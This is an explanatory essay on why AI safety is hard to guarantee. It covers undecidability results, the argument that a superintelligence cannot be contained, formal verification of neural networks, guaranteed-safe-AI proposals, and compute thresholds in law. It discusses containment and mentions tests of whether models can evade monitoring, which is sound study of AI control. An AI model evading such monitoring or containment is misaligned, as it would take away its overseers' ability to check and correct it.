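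2. It noticed that in several seeds the top bit positions of each 32-bit block were always zero, a mark of the generator lrand48.
3. It reconstructed the generator's internal state from the remaining bits.
4. It ran the generator backwards to its starting value, which was a clock time.

The recovered times fell between May 1997 and April 1998. The seed for P-256, one of the most widely used curves, was the 1,842nd candidate from a run that started on 16 August 1997. The reconstruction reproduces all 160 bits of each seed, so anyone can check it by running the generator forwards. news.at's *P-256 und die NSA* notes that the seed of one other curve remains unexplained.

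There are about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible 160-bit seeds. Someone who correctly suspects lrand48 and a clock time has only about 63 billion candidates to check, at 2,000 for each second of a year, and a small budget is ample for that. A list of 1,000 words gives 10³⁰ ten-word sentences, but none of them was the answer, so a larger budget for searching them would not have helped.

### What undecidability rules out

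A cap on computation guarantees little about what a program can find, and there are also limits on predicting what the program will do. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the run will ever stop.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, extends the result to every property of what programs compute, except properties that all programs have or none do. For example, no method can decide for every program whether it ever outputs the word "attack". The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as its length. It also doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program never outputs "attack". Many programs are easy to analyse, such as one that only prints "hello".

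The question becomes decidable with a time limit. We can find out whether a program outputs "attack" within a trillion steps on a given input by running it for that many steps and checking its output. The difficulty is now the amount of computation needed to get the answer.

The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, shows that more time lets programs solve problems that they can't solve with much less. Its proof also shows that no general method can predict programs much faster than running them:

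1. Suppose a predictor could tell, for any program and input, whether the program answers "yes" within a trillion steps, and needed only a billion steps to do so.
2. Write a program D that takes the code of another program, asks the predictor whether that program will answer "yes" when given its own code, and then gives the opposite answer.
3. Give D its own code. If the predictor forecasts "yes", D answers "no". If it forecasts anything else, D answers "yes".
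4. D takes only slightly more than a billion steps, well within the limit, so the predictor is wrong.

A predictor that is correct for every program must therefore take almost the full trillion steps on at least one of them. Some individual programs can be predicted much faster. For example, a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n takes about n steps, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the same answer in three arithmetic operations.

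### Whether anyone can contain a superintelligence

Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied this theory to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). They imagine a containment program that must decide, for any program and input, whether running it would harm humans. Their argument turns such a program into a solution to the halting problem:

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Build a new program that first runs T on I and, if T stops, does something harmful.
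3. The new program causes harm exactly when T stops on I.
4. A perfect judge of harm would therefore also decide whether T stops, which no program can do for every T and I.

The proof is valid, but it covers only judges that give the right answer for every program. A containment system can instead run only programs that come with a checked proof of safety. It will then never run a dangerous program, provided the safety proofs concern the right property. It will also turn away some harmless programs, because Rice's theorem guarantees that some will lack a proof or fail the judge's check. The practical question is whether useful AI systems are among them.

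The argument also works only if T has no time limit. If the containment system stops every run after a trillion steps, it becomes decidable whether a run causes harm, at least in a finite simulation of the world. But the simulation may take as long as the run, and it has to include everything the program could affect.

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Gabriel Melo and colleagues accept that no method can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned. They propose building systems from a limited set of operations that designers have proved aligned, and requiring every system to reach a final state after finitely many steps.

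This avoids the theorem, because designers no longer have to judge arbitrary programs. But halting doesn't make a system safe, since a program can do harm in its first ten steps and then stop. Combining safe operations isn't always safe either. Reading a private file may be harmless, and so may sending a message, but reading the file and then sending a message can leak its contents. The designers would have to prove that their safety property holds for every permitted combination of operations.

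Language models already halt if the operator limits the length of their output. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, however, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. A program could in principle run the model on each one, so how it responds is decidable, but no feasible amount of compute would be enough to finish. For systems that halt, the main obstacle is combinatorial explosion rather than undecidability.

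### Proving what a neural network will do

Verification tools are meant to cover all those inputs without testing each one. Many neural networks consist of units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so each unit is either on or off. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network is a linear function, and a standard algorithm can check whether its output stays within given bounds.

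A small example shows how splitting into cases can help. Suppose a network computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x) for x from −1 to 1, and we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1. Each unit can reach 1, so bounding them separately proves only that the output is at most 2. If we split on the sign of x, the output is x when x is positive or zero and −x when x is negative. Neither exceeds 1, which completes the proof.

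With n units there can be 2ⁿ cases. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying such networks is NP-complete. Their proof turns a satisfiability problem into a network, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For instance, the clause "A or B or not C" becomes

1 − max(0, 1 − A − B − (1 − C))

This equals 0 if A and B are false and C is true, and 1 otherwise. The outputs for m clauses add up to m exactly when all the clauses are true. Further units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A fast method for deciding whether the output can reach m would therefore solve every satisfiability problem quickly.

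Katz and colleagues tested their tool on networks for a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. Each network has 300 units, which allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of states. They still proved several safety properties, because their method splits on a unit only when necessary. If bounds on the inputs settle all but 20 units, about a million cases remain, compared with about a trillion if 40 are unsettled.

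The benchmarks in the 2025 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition ranged from these aircraft networks, with about 13,000 parameters each, to an image classifier with 138 million. Verifying the classifier is less impressive than its size suggests, because questions about image classifiers usually ask whether small changes to one picture can change its label, and these leave most units in the same state. A proof for one picture does not apply to the next. Leading language models are also far larger, and nobody has a formula that separates their harmful outputs from harmless ones.

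### The case for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, sets out a broader programme with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate that the system meets the specification, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't, assuming the world model is right.

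The best argument for this approach is that a powerful AI system could do the harder task, finding the proof, while a small, trusted verifier checked the certificate. People wouldn't need to understand the system or predict how it searches. The verifier could also check each proposed action instead of the whole network. For example, if an AI system writes a program to control a pump, the proof can cover just that program, which may be only a few hundred lines long.

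Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to a mathematical model, while harm happens in the physical world. No one has a model of human biology detailed enough to prove that a new molecule is harmless, and measuring the starting conditions precisely enough would also be hard. For these reasons, Dickson expects strong guarantees against the most serious threats to remain out of reach.

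A world model can allow for ignorance by covering a range of possible behaviour. In the pump example, it might assume only that the pressure sensor is accurate to within 5 per cent. A proof would then cover every error up to that size, but not a broken sensor. Widening the range makes the guarantee more reliable but the proof harder to find, because more designs can fail in some permitted case.

The programme therefore looks strongest for software, hardware and machinery with a narrow function, where engineers already write precise specifications. It is much weaker where harm depends on how people respond. A specification for "does not manipulate the user" would face the same problem as a mistranslated theorem in Lean.

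### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers can't wait for such proofs, and several have used training compute to decide which models need scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act doesn't prohibit such a model, but its developer must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the classification, and the European Commission can also classify models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

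Training compute has advantages as a trigger because developers can estimate it before training begins, and it is much easier to measure than the ability to do harm. It has two main weaknesses as a guarantee about models below the threshold.

One weakness of a limit on training compute is that it leaves out the compute a model uses after release. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training data, and generating a token takes roughly two per parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is under the EU threshold. Ten thousand copies generating 100 tokens a second each would use the same amount in about a year.

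A single difficult search needs far less compute. At the same speed, 10,000 copies running for 88 hours, like the agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, would use about 1 per cent of the training compute. Such a search would barely change the total even under a law that counted training and inference together, although the tests of h1 showed that the same model solves more problems when it has a larger budget for each one.

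The other weakness is that algorithms improve. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains in capability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 or 80 per cent of AI progress to algorithms.

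Kaplan was responding to a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to limit pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before further training. Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing this loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports these figures for OpenAI's models, where a higher score means greater capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
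|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against losses below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. A compute threshold can fail in the same way if one developer trains more efficiently than another.

Anthropic now recommends lowering the threshold for large developers from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish said this might affect Anthropic more than most other developers. But a lower threshold only delays the problem. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two thirds every year, a tenfold reduction would offset about two years of progress.

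The same trend weakens international agreements that would monitor only the largest computing clusters. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum user argues that clusters too small to attract monitoring may soon be able to train dangerous models, if they can't already. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its 2026 models, so the strongest ones could have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Compute also remains important for AI research, as McCandlish acknowledged, so monitoring large clusters could still slow a developer down.

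Kaplan prefers a combination of measures, including capability tests, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, auditors inside AI companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to develop its successor. Capability tests would catch an efficient model that a compute threshold missed. But they come after training has finished, and their results depend on how much compute the testers allow for each attempt.
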